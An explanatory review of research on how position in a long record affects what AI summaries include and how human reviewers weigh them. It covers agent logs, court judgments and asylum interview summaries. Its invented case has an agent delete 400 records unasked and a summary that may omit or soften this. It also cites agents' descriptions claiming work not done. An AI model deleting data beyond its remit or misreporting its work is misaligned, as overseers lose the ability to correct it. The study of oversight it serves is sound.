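# Serial position effects in AI summaries given to human overseers

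## What can change between a long record and a reviewer's decision

A serial position effect occurs when the position of information in a sequence, apart from its content, changes how much a reader uses it. Psychologists first described such effects in human memory, and researchers have since found comparable ones in language models, the AI systems that read and write text. Both can influence a decision when a model summarizes a long record, such as a case file, a patient history or an AI agent's log, and a human reviewer judges the matter from the summary. The model may use some parts of the record more than others because of where they appear, and the reviewer may then give some points in the summary more weight because of their order.

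Suppose a company uses an AI agent to move its customer records into a new database. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, issuing commands and reading the results. By evening it has taken 3,000 steps, and the log would fill several hundred pages. The log starts with the instructions and a sensible plan and ends with a series of passed tests. At about step 1,500, about 400 customer records failed to import. The agent judged them incomplete, deleted them and carried on. A reviewer must now approve or reject the day's work using a one-page summary written by a model.

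The case is invented, but decisions of this kind are familiar. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives dropping incomplete records as an example of a choice that may be reasonable but still needs the user's judgement, because it changes which population an analysis describes. The paper notes that the evidence for such choices is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. Reading everything is seldom practical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them.

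### Three points where position can matter

The model first selects information from the record, and it shows position bias if it makes less use of step 1,500 because that step lies in the middle. The summary may then omit the deletion at that step, or describe "deleted 400 customer records" as "cleaned up the data". Researchers grade summaries on coverage, the share of the record's relevant content that appears in the summary, and on faithfulness, the degree to which the record supports the summary's statements. A summary that omits the deletion can still be perfectly faithful, since every sentence in it is true, and nothing in it would prompt the reviewer to look further.

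The model also orders the items it keeps, so an item's position in the summary can differ from its position in the record. The model may follow the order of the record, which puts an event from the middle of the day near the middle of the summary. It may instead start with the items it ranks as most important, or fill in a template that puts problems at the end.

Some systems select and arrange information more than once. To monitor its models' computer-use feature for abuse, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries. It reports that this helps human reviewers with triage. In such a system, an item reaches the final summary only if it is included at each level, and the items next to it can change from one level to the next.

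When the reviewer reads the summary, the order of the evidence can change their judgement even though the evidence itself stays the same. This is called an order effect. A reviewer who reads about the passed tests first may see the deletion as a minor flaw in otherwise good work, while one who reads about the deletion first may wonder what the tests failed to cover.

A reviewer can partly compensate for the order of a summary by reading it twice, but can recover an item the model left out only by opening the log, which the summary was meant to spare them. Checking also doesn't always correct a false impression. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. The participants grew more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. They were not specialists and were not reviewing a record,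 so the result suggests a risk for reviewers but doesn't measure it.

### Memory and judgement

Psychologists use the words primacy and recency for two different findings. In a typical memory experiment, participants hear a list of perhaps twenty unrelated words and then write down as many as they can, in any order. A plot of the share of participants who recalled each word against its place in the list is usually U-shaped, and is called the serial position curve. Participants remember the first words (primacy) and the last words (recency) better than those in the middle. The usual explanation is that people rehearse the first words more and still hold the last ones in short-term memory when the test begins. If participants count backwards for a short time before the test, the last words lose most of their advantage while the first words keep theirs.

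In an experiment on judgement, two groups read the same evidence in different orders, and each participant then states a conclusion, such as the probability that a defendant is guilty. Primacy here means that early evidence influences the conclusion more, and recency means that late evidence does, regardless of what participants can recall afterwards.

How well a reviewer remembers an item can differ from how much it affects their decision. A reviewer with a one-page summary on the desk has hardly anything to remember, and could list every item while still giving the opening lines too much weight. People also sometimes forget the details of something that has already influenced their opinion. A U-shaped recall curve is therefore poor evidence that the middle of a one-page summary gets too little weight. The word "memory" is even looser when applied to language models, since the whole record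 may be in the model's input while it writes. The curves researchers draw for models plot how often a model uses a fact against where the fact appeared in that input.

### Why order should not matter, and when it does

An order effect counts as an error because of a property of Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form the rule works on odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × factor for item 1 × factor for item 2 × …

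Each factor is the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the factors gives the same product in any order.

Suppose the reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 9, a 10% chance, that the agent's work deserves rejection. Of the three items in the summary, the deletion is 12 times as likely in work that deserves rejection as in work that doesn't, the passed tests are half as likely, and a note that the agent made a full backup is a third as likely. The odds end at 1/9 × 12 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 2 to 9, which is a probability of 18%.

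| Probability that the work deserves rejection | Deletion, tests, backup | Tests, backup, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 10% | 10% |
| After one item | 57% | 5% |
| After two items | 40% | 2% |
| After all three | 18% | 18% |

A reviewer's judgments along the way vary widely with the order of the items, but the final judgment is the same. A reviewer who stops after one item will reach a different judgment, but on less evidence.

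The order in which a reviewer reads the items should not change the final answer, even if the items are not independent. For any two items A and B and a hypothesis H, the probability of both given H is P(A | H) × P(B | A, H), which equals P(B | H) × P(A | B, H). The factor for each item can depend on what came before it, but the product is the same in either order. For example, a backup may well mean more to someone who already knows about a deletion. A reviewer can also find the tests less reassuring after reading about the deletion without making a mistake, as long as the reverse order would have led to the same final answer.

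The order in which events happened is itself evidence, separate from the order in which a reader sees them. If the agent made its backup before deleting the records, the company can restore them. If it made the backup afterwards, the records are gone and the reassuring factor of a third no longer applies. Code reviewers also need to know the order of events. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, propose that summaries of an agent's log should list the checks it ran after its last edit and say whether it had seen a failure before its first edit. A test that passed before the last edit is no evidence about the final code.

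A summary can preserve the order of events by giving a time for each item or by listing the items in sequence. The writer can rearrange items that have times without losing this information, but if only the sentence order shows what came first, rearranging the sentences destroys that evidence. When a summary puts the most serious items first, their position shows how the model ranked them. A reader who knows this convention has reason to use position as a guide to importance, to the extent that the ranking is trustworthy.

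### Reviewers who already work from summaries

In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, began trials of a language model that condenses transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) draws on 334 cases that officials logged with the tool and 95 without it. Officials with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes less on each transcript, a 32% reduction. Specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. A sample of decisions showed similar quality in the two groups, but the summaries behind those decisions had all passed this check, so the pilot could not show how the rejected ones would have affected decisions.

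After the tool went into general use in April 2026, specialists checked a much smaller share of its summaries. They examined 203 between April and July. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by the campaign group Open Rights Group, puts that at 0.3% of the total, based on an estimate of the caseload. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) cites the ministry's reply to a freedom of information request, which said that 45 of the 203 (22%) failed. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, which Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives as 15% of the sample.

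Campaigners compare these figures with the pilot's 9%, but the tests behind them may differ. In live use, a summary fails if specialists find it unhelpful for understanding the basics of the case or score it 2 or lower for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts of the interview, but Illingworth points out that a bad relevance score cannot fail a summary. Position bias would cause omissions, so the failure rate could miss much of its effect. The published figures also aren't broken down by position in the transcript, so they don't show whether summaries cover the middle of an interview less well than its ends.

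How much an omission matters depends on whether officials still read the transcript. In the written parliamentary answer *Asylum*, Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, said that they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth replies that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record, but people who already know the outline of a case can read faster without skipping, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Officials are still under pressure to skip, however. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports a survey from July 2025, before the rollout, in which 84% of decision-makers thought that senior managers put quantity of output first. The pilot's summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

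Software teams face the version of this problem closest to the invented case. When an agent proposes a change to shared code, reviewers usually see the altered lines and the agent's own description, but not the log. Estes and colleagues write that most such proposals get no review, and that other agents often do the reviews that take place. They cite an analysis of 23,247 proposals in which the most common mismatch was a description that claimed work the code did not contain. A reviewer can catch such a claim by comparing the description with the code. But a deletion in a live database does not appear in the altered lines, so if the description omits it, the log may be the only place to find it.

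### The disputed questions

The most basic dispute is whether current models still neglect parts of a record because of where those parts appear. Some researchers find that summaries underuse the middle. Others reply that much of this pattern reflects where writers put important material, and that newer models show less of it. A model's general skill does not settle the question. In *Oversight of automated research via summarisation*, an experiment with invented languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated with 93% accuracy, but this skill did not carry over to the summaries it wrote for a weaker model. Reviewers may also depend on old models long after better ones appear. According to Open Rights Group, the asylum tool runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

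Findings about the readers are equally mixed. The order of information has changed people's judgements in many experiments, including some with professionals, but the direction and size of the change vary with how the experimenter asks for the judgement. A judge or an engineer with time to reread a single page may be fairly safe from these effects, but may also feel safer than they are.

How the two effects combine is the least settled question. If a model describes the deletion at step 1,500 vaguely and leaves it halfway down the page, a reader who gives most weight to the opening lines will discount it further. If the model moves the deletion to the top, the same reader will give it more weight. It is unclear which happens more often with current models and reviewers.

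## The case that AI summaries neglect the middle of a record

Summarising programs favoured the start of a text long before chatbots existed. News reporters put the main facts in their opening sentences, so programs trained on news articles learned to favour those sentences, a tendency researchers call lead bias. This did little harm in news, but in a meeting or a court case an important point can come up at any time. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues reported a different pattern in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave language models a stack of documents and a question answered by one of the documents, then varied that document's position. The models answered best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle, so a plot of their accuracy was U-shaped. Summarising is a different task, because the model isn't given a question that identifies which fact to look for. Ravaut, Sun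 and colleagues (2024) tested summarisation in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* and concluded that the U-shape appears there too.

Most later studies trace the content of summaries back to its place in the source. This shows which parts a model used but not why, since the opening of a document may contain more that is worth reporting. A few experiments instead move the same material around, so that only its position changes. There is also some evidence that models make more mistakes about the middle when they do mention it.

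### Where summaries take their content from

Ravaut and colleagues ran six models on ten collections of texts, including news stories, chat conversations, scientific papers, government reports and television scripts. They divided each source into 20 equal parts and counted how many of the summary's word pairs appeared in each part. Human summaries favoured the opening in eight of the ten collections, but the models generally favoured it much more. The model and human distributions differed significantly in 51 of 55 combinations of model and collection.

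The other arm of the U appeared when the researchers looked only at the text that fitted into each model's input. Most of the models could take in only 2,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so longer documents were cut off at that limit. Sentences in the first and last tenths of the remaining text contributed far more to the summaries than sentences in between. On medical papers and television scripts, every model tested produced a clear U. Document layout alone doesn't easily explain the models' heavy use of the last tenth, because in a truncated document that tenth is just the text before an arbitrary cut, not a conclusion.

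Those six models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now well out of date. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, found a similar pattern in somewhat newer models' summaries of court judgments. They used 1,049 Canadian legal opinions, which average about 4,400 words and run up to 63,000. Annotators had marked the sentences that state a legal issue, the court's reasons or its conclusion. These sentences make up 8% of the opinions but 67% of the human-written summaries. Eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, summarised each opinion in about as many words as the human summary. Another model scored the summaries by breaking each important argument into single facts and checking whether the summary contained them.

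The best of the eight models covered about 73% of the facts. Human summaries, which set the upper limit on this measure, covered 98%. Depending on the model, the AI summaries left out 28% to 47% of the facts and misstated only 3% to 6%. All eight models drew most on the start and end of the opinions, while the human summaries followed no fixed pattern.

Elaraby and Litman ran the same test on 40 papers about computer graphics. The important material in these papers was roughly where the models tended to draw from, and the best model's coverage was close to that of the human summaries, at 80% compared with 84%. A summary that favors the two ends seems to miss little when authors put the important points there, but a good deal when they don't. No author arranges an agent's log for a reader, so in this respect a log is probably more like the legal opinions than the papers.

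The legal result has some weaknesses. The curve depends on matching words between summary and source, and Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues criticise this method in *Not Lost After All* because it misses rephrased content. Elaraby and Litman also found that coverage scores fell as the average position of the important arguments moved later, but the correlations were weak, between −0.09 and −0.37, and some were not significant. Such correlations can show that models favour the start, but can't detect a dip in the middle. The models also covered courts' conclusions better than their reasons even when position was similar, so some of the unevenness comes from the type of content.

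Parliamentary debates are closer to a hearing or a meeting, since each part of the record belongs to a different person. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise European Parliament debates. They then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary and compared it with the original speech. All five models' summaries "systematically excluded" speeches from the middle of a debate. The summaries also represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and left-of-centre parties better than others.

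This method catches an omission that ordinary scoring can miss. If two members make similar arguments and the summary credits only one, it still includes most of the content and gets a high score for general coverage. But a reviewer may need to know who said or did something, such as which witness reported a fault or which of several agents approved a deletion. Parliaments don't assign speaking slots at random, however, so speeches in the middle may differ from those at the ends in more than position.

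Conversations in general support the view less than it might seem. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) tested how ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters summarised 2,773 English and French conversations, from short customer-service exchanges to council meetings of 10,000 words. It identifies the sentences that each summary reflects least and uses their positions to calculate whether the summary leans towards the start or the end of the conversation. In short English conversations, 37% to 47% of each model's summaries leaned towards the start and 23% to 32% towards the end. In French, nine of the ten models leaned towards the end more often than not.

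In long meetings the lean towards one end almost vanished, from about 1.5 on the benchmark's scale to less than 0.1. *PoSum-Bench* cautions that this may not be an improvement, since a model that covers a long meeting poorly can miss material everywhere. A more basic problem is that the measure subtracts a score for one end from a score for the other, so a summary that used both ends equally and skipped everything between them could score as balanced. *PoSum-Bench* also tested artificial summaries with known biases. In short conversations, those that copied random passages from the middle got higher bias scores than those that copied the opening. The benchmark is therefore decent evidence that small models favour one end of a short conversation, but it provides little evidence about the middle.

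### A score for favouring the beginning

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, put a number on how often a summary favours the start. They split each source into thirds and used a language model to turn each third, and the summary, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between two such lists is close to 1 when the texts are close in meaning. A summary counts as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeds its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05:

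primacy score = summaries where similarity to first third > similarity to middle third + 0.05, divided by all summaries

A summary with similarities of 0.87 and 0.81 would count, while one with 0.85 and 0.83 would not. The team tested four models on 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews, none longer than 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Product reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.6% | 6.1% |
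| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 5.4% | 4.9% |

So roughly 4% to 8% of summaries leaned clearly towards the beginning. The threshold is high compared with the average difference between the two similarities, which was at most 0.022. But Alessa and colleagues don't report how many summaries leaned equally far towards the middle. If 3% did, the net tilt would be about half the score. The score also doesn't account for whether the first third contained more material worth including.

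Despite the paper's title, the score measures texts, not their effect on readers. Nobody made a decision after reading these summaries, and the paper assumes the link to human bias from earlier psychology. The models were also small or old, even for 2025. An organisation can't use the figures to estimate how many of its reviewers a current model would mislead.

### Mistakes about the middle

A summary can mention an event but describe it wrongly. In the invented case of the database agent, a summary might report that the agent "repaired" the 400 customer records it had deleted. That would be worse than omitting the deletion, because the reviewer would think the matter was settled.

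Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, looked for errors of this kind. They used six collections of texts, including news articles and scientific papers, and most inputs contained five documents or sections. They tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Mixtral. A checking model called MiniCheck scored how well each document supported each sentence of a summary, and the researchers assigned the sentence to the document with the highest score.

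This assignment separates accuracy from coverage. If the researchers had checked whole summaries against each document, a perfect summary with one sentence about each of five documents would have scored only 20% for each, because four of its five sentences concern other documents. With the assignment, it scores 100% for each. A low score for the middle documents therefore means that the summary's statements about them have weaker support, however many there are.

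On four of the six collections, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last. Mixtral showed more of a steady advantage for the start. The pattern was closer to a straight line in a collection where models were told to compare what different news reports said. On the largest collection, with 100 documents and about 88,000 words per input, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did worse on the middle. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on the middle, though its average was lower than theirs.

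The weak spot also moved with the length of the input. The researchers gave each model one document, then two, and so on, and scored a new summary each time. On scientific papers, faithfulness fell as the input grew and then began to recover. Wan and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain length the models focus more on the end. An overseer therefore can't assume that the risk is highest at the midpoint of a record.

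Automated checking may have the same problem. The team used GPT-4o to judge whether existing summaries were faithful, and its accuracy changed by up to 7.8 percentage points when they rearranged the source documents. If an organisation has one model write summaries and another check them against the full record, both could be weakest on the same pages. Checking the summary against each document separately avoids this, and in the team's tests it was almost as accurate on average.

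### Moving the same material

The evidence so far could also be explained by the middle of a document being less important. Experiments that move the material address this objection more directly. Ravaut and colleagues placed one relevant document among four or six unrelated ones, labelled each document as relevant or irrelevant, and told the model to summarise only the relevant one. Position should make no difference to this task, but scores dropped noticeably when the relevant document was neither first nor last.

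The best position for the document varied by model. Xgen-7B and Mistral-7B did best with it at the start, Flan-UL2 with it at the end, and GPT-3.5 and the Llama 2 models with it at either end. When the document was in the middle, GPT-3.5's summaries contained less of its information and were less well supported by it. They read equally well wherever the document was, so a reader could not have detected the problem from their style.

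Ravaut and colleagues also replaced all the middle documents with unrelated ones. The models kept between 78% and 98% of their usual score, and the researchers concluded that models "largely ignore the middle". This seems too strong given their own figures. With only the first and last of five news articles, the models scored 91% to 100% of their usual level, probably because articles about the same event repeat each other. Adding three unrelated articles between those two lowered the range to 78% to 90%, which would not have happened if the models had ignored the middle.

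Wan and colleagues also ranked the documents in each input by similarity to a human summary. They put the highest-ranked documents at the start, in the middle or at the end, and had GPT-4o summarise each version. The table shows how faithful the summaries were.

| Material | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short scientific texts | 67.6% | 62.1% | 68.2% |
| News articles | 90.0% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
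| Sets of 100 documents | 62.7% | 66.5% | 84.6% |
| Sections of scientific papers | 91.5% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| Sections of medical papers | 92.6% | 93.4% | 92.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, models are less faithful when important documents are in the middle, but the results are mixed. The middle was the worst position in two collections and the best in two others. Those last two used sections of a single paper, so rearranging them also broke up the text and made the comparison less clear. The top three rows are a fairer test because their documents had no natural order to disturb. There, the middle scored between one and more than five points below the start, except on the sets of 100 documents, where it scored higher.

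Those large sets are the most relevant to long records because, at 88,000 words, they are about as long as the database agent's log. Position also had by far its largest effect in them, with summaries 22 points more faithful when the important documents were at the end than when they were at the start. In such a log, a deletion halfway through would be less likely to be summarized faithfully than the tests passed in the evening, but so would the instructions from the morning.

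Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, controlled for content more tightly. Ma collected 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, each with one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against, all of similar length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every set in all six orders, with an instruction to represent all sides fairly. The summaries were closer in meaning to each article when it came first than when it came second or third. Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in the similarity scores.

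The second and third articles did equally well, so this was an advantage for the first article rather than a dip in the middle. It appeared on only one of three measures. The other two, shared wording and factual support, did not differ significantly by position. Ma suggests that the first article influences the summary's vocabulary and framing more than its facts. A framing effect could still matter to an overseer. If a log opens with the agent's plan to "clean up" the customer data, a summary might describe the later deletion as a cleanup, even if it gets every fact right.

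### Newer models and several videos

The most recent models in these studies appear in work on video. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, gave nine models either two or four short clips at once and asked for a separate summary of each. They rotated the clips so that each one appeared in every position. For most of the material, a judge model then checked how many sentences of a human description the summary covered. With four clips, the team calculated a gap between the middle and the edges:

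gap = average coverage of clips 2 and 3 − average coverage of clips 1 and 4

A negative gap means that the model covered the middle clips less well. Among the seven open-weight models, the gap was negative in 33 of 42 tests. For the two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, it was negative in 5 of 12, which is no more than chance would produce. The negative gaps were all small, at less than five percentage points. In one typical case, Qwen3-VL-8B covered 43.9%, 41.2%, 40.5% and 42.9% of the descriptions of the four clips, in order.

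In one setting, the gap grew from 2.3 to 4.2 points when the team raised the requested length from two sentences per clip to six. The model apparently used more of the extra sentences on the clips at the edges. Asking for a longer summary may therefore not help a reviewer see more of the middle, at least with models like these.

Among the proprietary models, GPT-5.4 covered the second clip much less well than the first when given pairs of clips about household activities, and its summaries of the second clip were often vaguer. One mentioned a pit stop or loose tyres but not that anyone changed the tyres. Gemini-3.1-Pro strongly favoured the second clip in the same kind of pairs, and GPT-5.4's preference for earlier clips disappeared when there were four. Each test used only 27 groups of clips, so some of these differences may be noise. A model that describes every clip vaguely would appear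 unbiased, and Xu and colleagues point out that a stronger model can look more biased because it captures more detail in the positions it handles well.

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models than these two, and the evidence on text is even older. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash all have successors, and many of the open-weight models are far smaller than today's leading systems. The case for neglect of the middle is strongest for small models and for models from 2023 and 2024. Some of these are still in use, such as GPT-4o in the Home Office's asylum tool.

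### Errors near the end of the summary

Position can also matter in the text a model writes, not just the text it reads. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that unsupported statements are more common towards the end of long summaries. They had four models summarise articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, either in 100 to 200 words or at up to 30% of the original length. They split each summary into single facts, scored how well the source supported each fact, and averaged the scores for each fifth of the summary.

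In Llama-3.1-8B's long summaries of 8,000-token articles, the faithfulness score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Across all article lengths, the final fifth of this model's summaries scored 3 to 12 points below the average of the other four. Summaries by Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini also became less faithful towards the end. The decline was milder in short summaries. Only Mistral-7B showed little or no drop at most lengths.

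One possible explanation is that any summary starts with its best-supported points and ends with minor details that are harder to support. To test this, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news stories. The human scores dipped around the middle and recovered by the end, while Llama's fell below 0.6. The decline therefore seems to come from how the models write, and the researchers link it to the models' growing attention to their own earlier sentences.

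A model can neglect an item because it falls in the middle of the record, and can also misreport it because it falls near the end of the summary, where unsupported statements are most common. If a summary follows the order of events, its last lines describe the end of the record, which many models read relatively well but may then report less accurately. If it follows a template that leaves problems until last, the deletion from step 1,500 will appear in this less reliable part. The added risk is probably modest in a one-page summary. It would be greater in a ten-page report on a week of an agent's work, where a reviewer might turn straight to a final section headed "Issues".

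## The case that the bias reflects document structure and is fading in newer models

There are two independent arguments against the view that AI summaries neglect the middle of a record. The first is that writers often put important material at the start or end of a document, so a good summary will draw more on those parts and uneven coverage need not be a fault. The second is that older models did underuse the middle, but newer ones barely do.

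In some kinds of writing, position alone is a good guide to importance. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) cites an earlier summarising program that scored 40.1 on a common measure of word overlap when it used only the position of each sentence, compared with 41.3 for the full version.

Document structure could therefore explain lead bias without making it any safer for an overseer, whose records may not put the important information first. The measurement argument is reassuring only if models adapt to each document and include material from the middle when it is important.

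### Tracing a summary back to its source

Many of the U-shaped curves come from counting the word pairs that a summary shares with each part of its source. That method fails when the model rephrases. In an example from Rahimi and colleagues, the summary of a report on the 2015 British election states that the Liberal Democrats had lost three strongholds in the Highlands and Islands. Human annotators traced this to two sentences, one of which mentions the "defeat of Lib Dems". Word matching instead picked a sentence about the party holding its head high, because it contained the pair "Liberal Democrats". In the collection this example comes from, more than 80% of the word pairs in the summaries appear nowhere in the articles.

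The team replaced word matching with a cross-encoder, a language model that reads a summary sentence and a source sentence together and scores how close they are in meaning. For each summary sentence, the researchers score every source sentence, rank the scores and look for the largest drop. Only source sentences above the drop can count as matches, and their scores must also exceed the average by half a standard deviation. If the scores are 0.92, 0.85, 0.31, 0.28 and 0.20, the drop comes after the second score and the threshold is about 0.67, so the first two sentences count. If no sentence passes, the method keeps the one with the highest score.

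The team checked the method on 2,000 pairs of news articles and summaries in which annotators had marked the true sources. On the heavily rephrased collection, annotators had marked 78% of the sentences picked by the cross-encoder and 50% of those picked by word matching. Word matching underestimated how much summaries drew on the openings of articles and overestimated how much they drew on the endings, so it could mistakenly produce the rise at the end of a U-shaped curve. The check covered only short news articles, but the team also applied the method to papers and reports of about 9,000 to 11,000 tokens, which contain many more sentences that could match by chance.

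The experiments covered six collections of texts and five models: GPT-3.5 and four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In news stories and chats, the models drew on later material than human summarisers did. On a scale from 0 for the start of an article to 1 for the end, the human summaries in one news collection had an average source position of 0.32. The models' averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.42 because they took less from the beginning and more from the middle and later sections. Ravaut and colleagues, using word pairs, had instead found that models relied on openings more than people did. GPT-3.5 appears in both studies, so improvements in models can't explain the whole difference.

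Long documents gave mixed results. On government reports, GPT-3.5 and Llama drew on each part about as much as people did. On scientific papers, both differed from people, as did Mistral, which took 38% of its content from the first section, compared with 27% for human summaries. Rahimi and colleagues attribute the larger differences to models using the middle sections too little, so some neglect of the middle remains even under their better measure. They still conclude that models adapt to the type of document. However, a fixed positional bias could produce the same results if it happened to match human summaries of government reports better than those of papers.

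The case against a neglected middle rests mainly on sets of news articles, where the average source position was close to the midpoint. But a summary that drew equally on the two ends and ignored the middle would have the same average. The comparison with human summaries is more convincing. For GPT-3.5 and Phi-3, the whole distribution of source positions did not differ significantly from the human one. The difference was tiny for Llama and Qwen, and large only for Mistral. These inputs averaged about 3,000 tokens, far less than a day's log.

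In one experiment, the researchers joined unrelated articles or chats in pairs, using 500 examples from each of three collections. They gave each pair to the models in both orders and asked for the key point of each article. In 27 of 30 comparisons, the models chose material from the same places within an article whether it came first or second. But in 13 of 15 tests, the number of sentences they drew on from an article differed significantly with its position, and it usually rose when the article came second. Mistral drew on 18% more sentences from a news article when it came second, while Llama drew on about a quarter fewer from a chat.

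Rahimi and colleagues call these effects modest, but even a modest effect would matter to a reviewer if the summary left out the sentence that reported a deletion. A test with two articles also cannot show whether models neglect documents in the middle. The study weakens the evidence based on shared words. It does less to weaken the evidence from experiments that moved important documents around, or from Elaraby and Litman's fact-by-fact checks of legal summaries.

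### Smaller gaps in newer models

The evidence for progress comes mostly from question answering. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a version of the *Lost in the Middle* test on recent models. Each question came with 20 documents, only one of which held the answer. The researchers put that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last and asked the same 500 questions each time. They expressed the effect of position as one number:

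gap = accuracy at the best position − accuracy at the worst position

A model that answers 80%, 77%, 76%, 78% and 81% of the questions correctly at the five positions has a gap of 5 percentage points. The gap shows how much position can matter, but not which position is worst.

In English, the gap between the best and worst answer positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B (the smallest model tested), 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. In the original test, GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the answer was in the middle. GPT-5.2's gap amounts to about ten questions out of 500, and some of it may be chance, because even a model with no bias will usually score higher at some positions than at others.

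Some bias remains, as most of the models still did slightly better when the answer was at the beginning or end. The gaps tended to be larger in languages other than English, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic, though GPT-5.2 stayed below 3 points in all four languages tested.

Li and colleagues say that models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering are "nearly immune" to position. They base this on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. They also examined cases that V3.2 got right more often with reasoning switched on. In about two-thirds of them, reasoning had helped the model compare conflicting documents or pick out the relevant one.

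*HISA* (2026) supports this with a simpler test, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 found a single planted fact almost every time, wherever it lay in texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. But accuracy fell, particularly in the middle, when the researchers switched the model to a coarser method that selects whole blocks of text to attend to. Providers can run the same model in different ways, so an overseer who knows only the model's name may not know how well it reads the middle of a text.

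### Newer models that still miss the middle

A harder test gave less reassuring results. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of a long text. The rest of the text was filler, made up of other maths problems with worked solutions, other maths problems without solutions, or news and encyclopedia prose.

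With 64,000 tokens of worked problems as filler, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the target problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. With ordinary prose as filler, it solved 98% at the end and 100% in the middle. The failures therefore came from similar material nearby, not from length and position alone. Across the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end.

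The team then tested four newer models. The table gives their scores at 64,000 tokens, with MiMo-v2-Flash for comparison.

| Model | Worked problems: end | Worked problems: middle | Unanswered problems: end | Unanswered problems: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash (older) | 96% | 8% | 98% | 4% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 84% | 30% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 64% |
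| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 82% |

When the filler was worked problems, three of the four newer models stayed within 6 points of their score at the end. When the problems were unanswered, all four fell by 16 to 56 points across the three text lengths tested.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 16 to 32 points in these tests with its reasoning switched on, which conflicts with the finding that reasoning models are nearly immune. The filler probably explains the difference. Li and colleagues chose irrelevant documents at random, and a model can easily tell most of those from the one that answers the question. It is harder to pick out one maths problem among other unanswered problems, and it may not be obvious which one to solve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may be measuring distraction by similar questions as well as position. Still, when they repeated the target problem at the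 end of an 8,000-token text, all nine models returned to within 4 points of their end score. Each score is based on only 50 problems and has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

An agent's log probably resembles the repetitive filler more than the prose, since thousands of steps use the same commands and return similar results. The deletion at step 1,500 might look much like the routine operations around it. Developers' published results do little to help an overseer judge this risk. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-text benchmarks in the main results tables for the four newer models and found none.

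In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) planted invented facts in condensed versions of Balzac's novels and asked four models 30 questions about each text. Some questions could be answered with a fact as stated, and others required an inference. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on inferences fell to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle and recovered towards the end. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed steady wherever the facts were placed. In the longest text it could process, GPT-5 mini found all ten planted facts when most were near the two ends and none when they were clustered around the middle.

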